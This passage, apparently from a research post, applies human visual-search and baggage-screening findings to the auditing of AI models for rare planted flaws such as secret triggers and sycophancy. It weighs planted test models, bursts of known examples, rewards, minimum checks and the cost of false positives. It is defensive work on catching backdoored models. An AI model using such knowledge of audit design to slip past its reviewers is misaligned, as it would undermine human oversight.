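Researchers could also test whether expecting a flaw makes agents search longer or accept weaker evidence. At fixed points in each audit, the researchers could copy the agent's conversation and ask the copy for a verdict while the original continues undisturbed. If agents that expect a flaw report more flaws than the others after the same amount of work, they are probably accepting weaker evidence or reading it differently. If they report more only because they continue after the others have stopped, persistence is the better explanation.

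The 50% message would show whether certainty has a special effect. If it prolonged the search as much as the message of certainty, raising the possibility of a flaw might be enough. Agents that received no message could estimate the probability of a flaw at the start, again through a copy, to show their prior.

The experiment would be harder to run with human auditors. Some would be told that a clean model certainly has a flaw, so participants would have to agree in advance that some information might be misleading and learn the truth afterwards. Each person should examine only one model, because someone who found nothing in several would have reason to doubt what they were told. Hundreds of week-long audits would be too expensive, so researchers might have to use shorter tasks, such as an hour of reading conversations with a model.

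### Artificial targets in routine work

Many airports try to keep screeners alert with *threat image projection*. While a screener examines passengers' bags, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of the scans. It then records whether the screener noticed the threat and gives them feedback. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

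Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of artificial threats. The rate for real threats may differ, because some artificial ones are recognisable as such. Based on 51 screeners' ratings of 600 images, an estimated 34% of the images with artificial threats contain a visible fault or an unrealistic situation. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie in plain sight on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images showing loose items in trays but only 8% of those showing bags.

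Screeners could learn to look for these faults instead of weapons. Similarly, if the person who plants the flaws always uses the same training recipe, model reviewers could learn to look for traces of that recipe instead of the flaws themselves.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that had not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from threat image projection are classified.

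Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who had to find a T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. For 50 students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and came with feedback. Another 52 students saw 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra displays, and their false alarms did not detectably increase. They also spent about 8% longer searching displays that had no T.

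Later experiments suggest that the extra displays mainly changed where people looked. When students had to search for both T and O, extra displays with only one of these letters did not help them find the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, the extra displays raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students looked at about the same number of items before giving up on an empty display (16.8 out of 24, compared with 16.5). They tended to look first at items that resembled the target they had seen most in the extra displays.

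Planted flaws might therefore help reviewers find similar flaws without making them more persistent. For example, reviewers who keep receiving models with planted sycophancy may get better at spotting sycophancy but not at finding a secret trigger. A varied set of planted flaws would probably help more, but it would take more work to prepare. An organisation would have to add 32 flawed models for every 100 real ones to raise the share of flawed models in a queue from 1% to 25%, the level in the T experiment's scattered version.

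### Short bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave feedback only during bursts of frequent targets. After practising on 300 baggage images, people searched 1,000 images, of which 2% contained a target (Cox and colleagues say 1%), interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images. People missed no larger a share of rare targets than of common ones. However, they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

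In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested how professional screeners responded to a burst of bags in which weapons were more common. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of bags, and weapons were rare in all but the fourth. They detected weapons better in the fourth set and also in the fifth. Practice could explain some of the improvement in the fifth set, but Chen and Howe report that the burst improved screeners' sensitivity as well as making them more willing to report a weapon.

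Chen and Howe also note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen searches. If the same is true in audits, bursts would suit reviewers who read hundreds of conversations with a model. A reviewer could read a short batch containing known examples of flawed behaviour every hour or so, which would take much less work than auditing extra models.

### Paying more for rare finds

Another way to make rare flaws worth looking for is to pay more for finding them. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked people to look for any of three household objects among eight items on a screen. Half of the displays contained one of these objects. One object appeared in 70% of those displays, another in 20% and the third in 10%. In one experiment, 36 people could earn 1 point for finding the most common object, 2 for the next most common and 7 for the rarest. In another, 36 people earned 2 points whichever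 object they found. Only correct answers within a second earned points, and each point was a ticket in a lottery with three £25 prizes.

The rare object appeared one seventh as often as the common one but carried seven times the reward, so both offered the same total reward. People were still slower to find the rare object and missed it more often. The gap was smaller than when the two objects carried equal rewards, but this comparison was exploratory and used two separate groups. Raising the reward in proportion to rarity may therefore not be enough to offset the effect of rarity on a search.

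People in this study also earned points for correctly saying that no target was present, which discouraged them from reporting one every time. An organisation that pays reviewers for confirmed flaws could copy this by mixing models with known answers into the queue and paying for good Brier scores on them.

### Minimum effort and a named person

An organisation could require a minimum amount of work on every model, whatever the reviewer expects to find. The evidence suggests that it shouldn't define this minimum only in hours. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among the measures that failed to help Wolfe and colleagues' participants find rare targets. The title of Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggests a possible reason, which is that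 people's minds can still wander during the extra time.

Expecting many targets doesn't keep people thorough. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology studies in which 41–76% of cases were abnormal. Time per case fell by 9–23% over a session. In one study, radiologists and trainees viewed 100 chest CT scans at a fixed scrolling speed, and their detection rate still fell by 41 percentage points. The scans came in only a few orders, so harder cases late in the session might explain part of the drop.

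A minimum set of tasks may work better. Reviewers could be required to compare the model with the version it came from, try several kinds of trigger and retest any odd answer a set number of times. They could also have to report the most suspicious behaviour they found, even if they think it is harmless. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which asking people to select the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether there was a target, removed the low-prevalence effect. But the effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the selected item was really a target. The reviewer could therefore pass the most suspicious behaviour to a second person for further tests instead of deciding alone whether to dismiss it.

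Any minimum will waste time on clean models. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an auditor with a prior of 0.1 should stop after 34 hours. Requiring a 95% chance of finding a flaw if one is present would extend this to 60 hours. The extra work would find one more flaw for every 75 models and take about 1,800 hours per additional flaw. That is too long if a find is worth only 1,000 hours, as in the example, but it could be worthwhile if a missed flaw would harm thousands of users.

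Even after completing the required checks, reviewers may drop an odd result because nobody has to explain it. An organisation could assign each odd result to a named person, who would save the exact prompt and settings, choose the next test, and close the case only with a cause or a written reason for stopping. This person would need paid time and permission to leave a case unexplained. Otherwise, they might accept the first harmless explanation to finish the case.

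No study described here tests such a rule. The nearest evidence is an experiment in Becker and colleagues' review. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Making people accountable might therefore help without solving the problem that rare flaws are missed more often.

### False accusations and trust

Measures that make reviewers less strict will produce more false positives. Suppose a measure raised the detection rate of Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning agent by eight percentage points but doubled its false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, the agent would catch eight more attacks in 10,000 jobs and wrongly report another 99 customers. About a quarter of its reports would then be correct, down from 36%.

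Planted flaws could also damage reviewers' trust, especially if someone spent a week on one thinking it was real. Chen and Howe told their participants about the artificial targets because they thought radiologists in a clinic could not be deceived. Adding these displays raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants still searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under the usual procedure, in which two people check each image.

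So openness need not remove the effect on persistence, although only 14 people took part in the searches. However, the evidence that sensitivity improved was weak, and in a second experiment with more realistic tumours, both correct finds and false alarms increased. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

Deceiving reviewers can increase detection too. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* reports that people found more targets, but also raised more false alarms, after researchers misled them about how many they had missed. But reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to ignore later feedback, even when it was true.

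It would be safer to tell reviewers that some models in the queue have planted flaws, without saying which, and to reveal that a flaw was planted as soon as a reviewer reports it. Reviewers would then waste no time looking for its root cause. They would also not dismiss a real flaw as part of the test, because they would know that any finding not identified as planted still needed an explanation. The planted models should stay in the organisation's own queue, because on a public website they could harm users and waste the time of outside researchers who never agreed to take part.
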